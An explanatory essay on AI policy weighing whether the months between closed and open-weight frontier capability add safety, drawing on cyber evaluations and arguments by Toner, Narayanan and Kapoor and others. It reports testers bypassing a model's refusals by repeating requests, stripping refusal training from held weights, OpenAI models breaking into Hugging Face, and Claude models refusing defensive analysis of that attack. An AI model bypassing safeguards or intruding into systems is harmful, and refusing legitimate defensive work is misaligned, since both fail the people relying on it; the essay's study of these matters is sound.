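# The sceptical case that the open-weight lag buys little safety

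## What the open-weight lag is and how it is measured

The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed AI model and when it appears in a model that anyone can download. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten, depending on the test. The lag matters to AI policy because many researchers and officials treat it as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous capability, their developers can monitor who uses it, and defenders can fix the weaknesses it exposes. Sceptics doubt that these months add much safety.

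### Weights, and what publication undoes

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers until the output is good. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and train it further.

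The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. An open-weight developer may attach a licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. But the developer cannot recall the copies, which people can store on private machines, pass on and run where nobody can monitor their use.

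The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous skills. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the safeguards that are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. A closed developer can monitor requests, run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous inputs and outputs), ban users, fix a safeguard once someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model altogether. These measures depend on controlling access, so they don't work on a copy running on someone else's machine. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

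Anything trained into the weights stays in them when they are released, including refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote in its assessment of one Chinese model that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well those resist jailbreaks. Leaving a skill out of the model should last longer. In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had scaled down the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing such material from training is a good balance of cost and effect, "but it's not perfect".

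These models come up most often in the debate:

| Model | Developer | Access | Released | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight | April 2026 | One of two open models in AISI's July study |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI (China) | Open-weight | June 2026 | The other open model in that study |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open-weight | July 2026 | Passed GLM-5.2 on cyber tests |
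| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | August 2026 | Successor to GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | November 2025, February 2026 | Yardsticks for the open models above |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected organisations only | April 2026 | A large jump in cyber capability |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | April 2026 | A similar jump in the same month |
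| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | June 2026 | Top of the general rankings in mid-June |

### Computing a lag

The lag is the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, which gives a lag of 3.4 months.

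Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index. The 3.4-month lag measured how long ago closed models had first reached the level that open models had just reached, not how long open models would take to reach Fable 5's level. The time-window argument depends on how long defenders have before today's best closed capabilities become downloadable. The measured lag is a good estimate of that time only if the next gap closes about as fast as the last one did.

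### The lag in cyber capability

AISI's study is the most detailed measurement of the lag for a dangerous skill. It covers two kinds of test, which give different results for the same model.

One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting it, or working out how a piece of software functions without its source code. AISI graded the tasks by who could normally solve them: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Opus 4.6 dates from February and GLM-5.2 from June, so the lag is four months. DeepSeek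 V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five months.

The other test is a cyber range, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker already inside the network must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a little under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

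From these results AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the cyber range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-size model released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro's lag there was at least seven months. The apparent narrowing is also based on only two open models.

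AISI acknowledges several limits to its findings. It did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. The simulated networks, or ranges, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI used few ranges, so it gives those results less weight than results from the narrow tasks. The findings cover only cyber skills, and they do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

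AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly answered that last question when they tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The testers also ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, in any of the 41 cases; the strongest closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

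The two institutes called their results for Kimi K3 preliminary and gave no lag in months. One other test suggests a rough figure of about half a year. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its long-horizon suite at the end of 2025, that closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and that Kimi K3 has now reached the same threshold. However, Irregular also found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tests.

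GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, came closer. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5 per cent on one vulnerability-detection benchmark, just above the 83.8 per cent scored by Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. The same model can therefore have no measurable lag at finding flaws but a clear lag at exploiting them.

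Two later assessments of GLM-5.3 are hard to reconcile. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on a cyber index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, at a level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The assessments may differ partly because Fasano and colleagues focus on one ability, while Barry uses an index. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Barry's figure is the better one to use, and it gives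 no sign that the cyber lag kept shrinking after AISI's study.

### The general lag, and why estimates differ

Estimates of the lag in general capability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months and 8 points.

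A comparison across 17 benchmarks, also from 2026, gives longer gaps. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually at every 5 per cent, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the organisers withhold.

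The comparison between public and private tests is the most informative result because it uses the same method for both. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on a familiar test. If open developers do more of this than closed ones, public scores overstate how good their models are. The private figure also has faults, several of which make the gap look too long. To protect their questions, some organisers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can degrade performance unnoticed. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests. The analysts suspected that the gap on real work is wider still, since the big closed firms learn from more paying customers, but they called this speculation.

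Counting rungs also tends to give a longer lag than matching a model to its nearest equal. When an open model passes several rungs at once, the tally includes the lower ones, which closed models may have passed long before. This is why Kimi K2.5 has a ten-month data point in the tally, although the model was less than ten months behind.

Epoch AI's single score avoids that problem but is imprecise. Its estimate for Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, is 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released in April 2026. The models probably share some of the error, so comparisons between them may be more reliable than the interval suggests. Even so, the average lag over several releases is more reliable than the lag of any one release.

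The estimates also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly over about the same period, and in the 17-benchmark tally, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. This may be because the lag in cyber skills followed a different trend from the lag in other capabilities.

The newest general figure is shorter than all of these. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release. By 3 December, the date of Raschka's article, the count for K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, because it grows daily until a stronger open model appears.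 The time available to prepare for a downloadable model with Fable 5.1's abilities was still 64 days.

Even that figure depends on which dates are used. Raschka counts from the public release of a closed model, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This can matter a lot for a model like Mythos Preview, which selected defenders had from April and Anthropic never put on general release. The lag ends when the open model's weights are published, which can come after the model's launch. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The 64-day figure also doesn't apply to cyber attacks, because K3.1 Pro is one of the models whose offensive skills developers had cut back.

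### The existing lag and an imposed delay

Critics of the time-window argument often fail to separate the claim that the existing lag gives little safety from the claim that lengthening it, by law or by agreement among developers, would add little more. Either claim could be true without the other. Four months may be too short for hospitals and water companies to repair their systems while a year would be enough, in which case the present lag does little and a longer one might do a great deal. Or the present lag may be valuable because defenders fix the worst flaws first, and further months may add less and less. Evidence from past lags bears directly on the first claim, while the second requires a judgement about a delay that nobody has yet tried at scale.

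Small versions of such a delay exist. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety checks. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Removing cyber skills from a model before publication is a narrower delay, which lengthens the lag for attacks and leaves it almost unchanged for everything else.

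How much any of these measures adds to the lag depends on who else is publishing weights. On 3 December, by Raschka's count, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The overall lag would still have been 93 days if Amazon had withheld Ergo's weights, but it would have grown if Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro's, to 177 days or to less if another open model fell between the two.

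## The argument that the lag buys time for safety

People who make the time-window argument usually accept that dangerous AI capabilities will eventually spread. They argue that the months before then are valuable because society can use them to prepare. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In 2025 she proposed using it as an alternative to permanently restricting dangerous models.

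Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from an argument common in AI safety circles. The argument is that advanced AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, and enough people want to do such things that some will try. Society cannot reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions, so the only way to manage the risk is to prevent wide access to these models. Toner accepts every step except this conclusion. She found an unusually clear statement of the conclusion in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in technical safeguards. She objects to the goal of denying access indefinitely, not to the measures themselves.

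### Why permanent denial fails

Toner objects that although training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once one developer has reached it. She wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

The mechanism behind this appears in Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends an amount of money i on computing. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, f_a, determines how good a model those operations produce. The model's performance p is therefore

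p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead.

The cost of training a model to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and that the computation needed for this task halved every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, which is close to how fast it fell.

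Permanent denial fails because of the access effect, but the performance effect still creates a buffer, since the developers with the most computing power usually reach a dangerous capability before everyone else. Pilz and colleagues concluded that the success of society's defences depends on the length of that delay. They noted an exception where performance has a ceiling, because leaders then run out of room to improve and smaller developers catch up.

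Open-weight release makes the buffer shorter than the falling cost of training alone would suggest. An attacker who downloads a model pays nothing for its training, so the buffer ends when one well-funded developer reaches the capability and publishes the weights. That can happen long before training such a model becomes cheap. Running the model can be cheap too. AISI compared pairs of models at advertised prices, on tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The difference was smaller for the stronger pair, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

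Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time. For example, someone who wants to know how fast AI is approaching human-level ability can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid. More people can reach that level every year, so a rule against it has to cover more people. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem. Toner wrote that export controls on chips can limit how many countries train frontier models, but they cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

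She uses uranium to illustrate the difficulty. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs a lot of highly enriched material, which few facilities can make. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly concludes that controls on computing power may influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, and that society will need to use the extra time.

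Some people reply that the frontier is what counts, because a defender with a newer model can always beat an attacker with an older one. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of using the buffer, not as a reason to aim for permanent denial.

### What the buffer is for

During the buffer, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but cannot do yet. Toner proposes spending that time on defences large enough to matter.

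Against cyberattacks, she suggests a mass programme to warn the operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security. She would also reward companies for building defensive tools with the best models available, so that new abilities reach widely used security software before attackers get them, and she suggests a plan for recovery after a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, factories that can scale up production quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials. She presents these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

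In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures "societal adaptation", which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They sort the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Under this scheme, DNA screening avoids an attack, hardened software defends against one, and a recovery plan limits the damage of one that succeeds.

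Few of the defences Helen Toner described in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* depend on having the most advanced AI. She objected to the habit of asking only whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. She said that much of the work against bioterrorism involves neither AI nor biological materials, such as police work to detect plots early. Where AI tools do help, she thought the harder task was getting finished products to the people who run water plants and power grids.

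The buffer is also longer than the open-weight lag, because it begins earlier. In Toner's account, it starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. By then, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having this ability.

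There are therefore two ways to lengthen the time governments have to prepare. One is to forecast better, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner recommended that AI companies disclose the results of their capability and risk tests, which they currently share or withhold as they choose. Disclosure would let governments start preparing earlier.

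The other way is to delay wide availability through limited, targeted measures. Toner sees the current practice, in which frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later, as valuable friction. But she doubts that any single measure would preserve it. Anthropic had attributed over 16 million exchanges with its models to attempts at distillation (training a model on another's outputs) by three Chinese firms. Toner told the senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. If she is right, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag somewhat but wouldn't guarantee that it lasts.

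Toner also acknowledged that the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Infrastructure operators might find their security too hard to overhaul. Several threats might arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international crises. In that case, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances."

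In the interview she argued that a dangerous transition is likely even if AI favours defenders in the long run, because a disaffected teenager can put a new model to use far sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can update their old code. She wanted people to plan for a transition rather than for permanent danger, but added that this might not be enough. Her argument covers only people misusing AI, and she was much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

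The warning has become more pressing since 2025. Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years", and estimates for cyber skills are now four to seven months, at the short end of that range.

### The window for cyber defenders

AISI's version of the argument is narrower. In a July 2026 study, it described the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the most capable closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This time starts when a closed model arrives rather than when it is forecast, and it helps only defenders who can use that model. Software companies can then look for and repair flaws before a future open model can find them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing put this idea into practice in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations.

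In June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were similarly urgent, writing in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

A few months might matter because finding a flaw is now much quicker than repairing it. As Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing*, developers have to test a patch for conflicts with other software, and then the administrators of each affected system have to test it again while keeping their services running. Rushing is dangerous. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports across the world. If AI reveals flaws faster than people can work through these steps, the backlog itself becomes the threat. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals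 could treat the disease but couldn't admit patients as fast as they arrived. A head start lets defenders begin on the backlog before attackers can exploit the flaws.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which is useful only if someone develops a vaccine in the meantime. China's "zero Covid" policy gave its citizens about two years of free movement inside the country. But its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and few of the vulnerable elderly took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. The two writers fear the same outcome for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which have long underinvested in security and cannot easily hire experts. They want governments to decide which of these organisations need help first, pay to have frontier models turned into tools they can use, and send engineers to install them. One American programme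 of this kind is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems.

Tests of closed models also give warning of what open ones may soon do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published in December. The test used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong protections and no planted attack path. AISI gave each model a starting machine on the network, no login details, and the goal of taking control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

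Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, such a warning is more useful when it comes from a closed model, because defenders would have had no time to act on it if the first model to succeed had been open. If the lag of six to seven months that Barry found for cyber skills holds, defenders have until some point in 2027 before an open model can do the same.

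### Four premises

The time-window argument needs four things to be true, at least in part.

**Closed access restrains attackers.** A closed developer's controls, such as monitoring and account bans, can help without stopping everyone, as long as they turn away a good share of the people who would otherwise get help or expose them to being caught. Open models offer much less resistance. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped with exploits and network attacks without refusing when the British and American institutes tested it. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

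**The model is what attackers lack.** The argument requires that some would-be attackers have the motive and everything else they need except the skill that a model supplies. Ee and Kraprayoon give a reason to think that cybercrime is such a case. Many small organisations with poor security have escaped attack because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attackers would remove that protection. If attackers lack something else, such as laboratory experience, the lag only delays their access to a tool they could not have used anyway.

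**Defenders use the months.** Arguments for this premise are mostly about what defenders could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Aspen Digital reviewed the months after Mythos Preview was announced and found that new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

The premise is also harder to satisfy in biology than in computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that defence against engineered viruses takes years even in the best case. Pilz and colleagues had anticipated this problem and advised governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that heavily favour attackers. That advice is hard to reconcile with Toner's point about cost. Where defences take years, a buffer of months is too short, and she expects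 longer restrictions to become more invasive and less effective. However, some of the biological defences she mentions, such as DNA screening, could be ready sooner than a vaccine.

**The delay helps defenders more than it hurts them.** Defenders and researchers use open models too. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, that no developer can withdraw them, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns of an "offensive overhang" if developers deny advanced cyber tools to all defenders, who would then face attackers using similar ones. It proposes differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon add drawbacks that have little to do with attacks: useful products arrive later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims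 about a restricted model, and organisations are divided into those with access and those without.

One variant of the argument would make the third premise a condition of release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they add that evaluators should judge safety under current conditions, which would include the state of society's defences. The window would then last until the defences were ready, rather than until competitors caught up. But this works only if every developer able to build such a model agrees to wait, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release.

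### A formula for the value of a lag

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. Let V be the number of successful attacks that a lag prevents, on balance:

V = L × h × b × s + G − C

The table explains each term and gives it two values. The numbers are all invented and only illustrate how two people can accept the same lag but disagree about its worth.

| Term | Meaning | Believer | Sceptic |
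|---|---|---|---|
| L | Months of lag | 5 | 5 |
| h | Attacks attempted a month | 10 | 10 |
| b | Share of attacks for which the model is the missing ingredient | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| s | Share of those that closed access stops | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| G | Attacks prevented after release by defences built in the window | 8 | 2 |
| C | Attacks that succeed because defenders and researchers lacked open models | 5 | 5 |

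The believer assumes that attackers make 50 attempts during the lag, that the model is the missing ingredient in 25 of them, and that closed access stops 15 of those 25. This gives V = 15 + 8 − 5 = 18. The sceptic also assumes 50 attempts, but with the model as the missing ingredient in only 10, of which closed access stops 3. This gives V = 3 + 2 − 5 = 0.

No single change accounts for the whole difference between the believer's V and the sceptic's. If the believer adopts only the sceptic's value for b, V falls from 18 to 9. With only the sceptic's s it falls to 10.5, and with only the sceptic's G it falls to 12. Because b and s are multiplied together in the first term, a sceptic who showed that either was close to zero would remove nearly all of that term, however long the lag.

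The first term mostly measures harm that is postponed. An attacker who cannot get help from a closed model in March may get it from an open one in August. The delay still has some value, since victims are spared for a few months and some attackers will give up or be caught. Only G lasts, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the weights are released. If every postponed attack eventually took place unless the new defences stopped it, the first term would drop out and V would be G − C, which is 3 for the believer and −3 for the sceptic. G should likewise include only the defences that the lag made possible, so a hospital that would have replaced its old computers anyway adds nothing to it.

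The formula also applies to an imposed delay. If G and C stay fixed, each extra month prevents 3 attacks under the believer's assumptions and 0.6 under the sceptic's. In practice, G would rise because defenders would build more in a longer window, and C would rise because they would spend longer without open models. An extra month is worth having only if the attacks it prevents, plus the increase in G, exceed the increase in C.

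Counting attacks gives a stolen customer database the same weight as an engineered pandemic. A fuller calculation would weight each attack by the harm it could do, and a small chance of a very large disaster could then outweigh everything else. It would also use separate figures for cyber and biological attacks. A few months may be enough to patch a widely used program, which would raise G for cyberattacks. If Amodei is right about how long biological defences take, G for a pandemic virus would be close to zero after the same few months, and almost all of the lag's value would come from postponement.

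## Who doubts the argument, and what they conclude

Sceptics have different reasons for doubting that the lag provides much safety. Some think that most of the obstacles to causing harm lie outside the model. Others think that publishing weights protects society, or that restricting them gives too much power to a few companies. Pessimists take the dangers very seriously and think a few months is too short to prepare for them. These groups disagree about what to do, and several sceptics think the existing lag is useful.

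### Obstacles downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, in the systems an attacker has to get past. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades.

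Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone planning a phishing attack might use a model to gather personal details from social media, choose targets among a company's staff and write each of them a persuasive email. The request for an email looks the same whether the purpose is marketing or theft, and a model that refused it would be useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work no matter who or what wrote the message. They grant that training models to refuse makes attacks somewhat harder for casual attackers.

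They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. Like Toner, they think falling costs make such limits harder to enforce. They also argue that a single leak of a model's weights can defeat the limits, and that the limits leave many products dependent on the same few models and the same flaws. Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They support open releases as part of this, but cautiously, because wide release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared.

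*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the gap between the frontier and what the public can get at a few months at most. If restriction can delay access by only that long, they write, the urgent task is to prepare for wide availability. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such changes can be disruptive. Teenagers once used new kinds of malware to bring down leading shopping sites, and the two expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

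Toner would agree with much of this, but she would use limited measures to preserve the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that, as the capability became easier to reach, such measures would escalate from controls on chips to controls on open weights, and then to required approval for every new model. They therefore object mainly to imposing a delay.

Downstream defences also help only once someone has built them. Email filters took decades to become good, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the American federal government has taken little concrete action even on measures with wide support. A hospital with years of unpatched software flaws has no defence as mature as an email filter, so a delay is more valuable to it until it does.

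### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to test claims that open models are dangerous. They ask how much risk these models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. An open model that explains some piece of biology adds little if Wikipedia already explains it. Their framework has six steps, which they illustrated with tools that search software for flaws:

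1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own systems, protect them in several layers and pay outsiders to report flaws.
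4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably tell malicious searches from legitimate ones.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against any added risk. Language models can make fuzzers more thorough and help to explain malware.
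6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Faking such an image in Photoshop takes skill, but once someone has adapted an open image model to a particular person and shared it, non-experts can use it easily. Many image models also run on a phone.

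The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these six weren't necessarily wrong, but couldn't establish an added risk by themselves. The gaps in the analysis didn't show that the risk was small either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

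The low 2024 estimate for cyber risk assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence does not shift dramatically as models improve. The time-window argument is that the lag gives defenders something close to the first of these, and Anthropic sought much the same through Project Glasswing. Anyone who cites the estimate to show that the lag is worthless therefore needs another reason to expect defenders to stay ahead.

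The result also depends on the baseline. The usual comparison is with the models and tools already available, but valuing a delay means comparing publishing a model now with publishing the same model some months later. If defences would be no better by then, a release could add a lot of risk by the first comparison and little by the second.

Another difficulty is that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise the risk by 63 per cent.

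Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat this warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it, so a longer lag would justify lighter checks. But it also makes the threshold for release depend on how resilient society is at the time, so a capability too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable once defences improve. Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models, has therefore endorsed a version of the time-window argument.

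### Openness as protection

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that openness itself protects people. It says open systems can be the basis for more secure ones because anyone can examine them, while only a closed developer's staff can see inside its models. It accepts the criticism that open models lack guardrails, but answers that guardrails also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work of analysing the attack, so Hugging Face used a version of the open model GLM-5.2 instead. The article concludes that the United States should not penalise open-weight models or ban Chinese ones.

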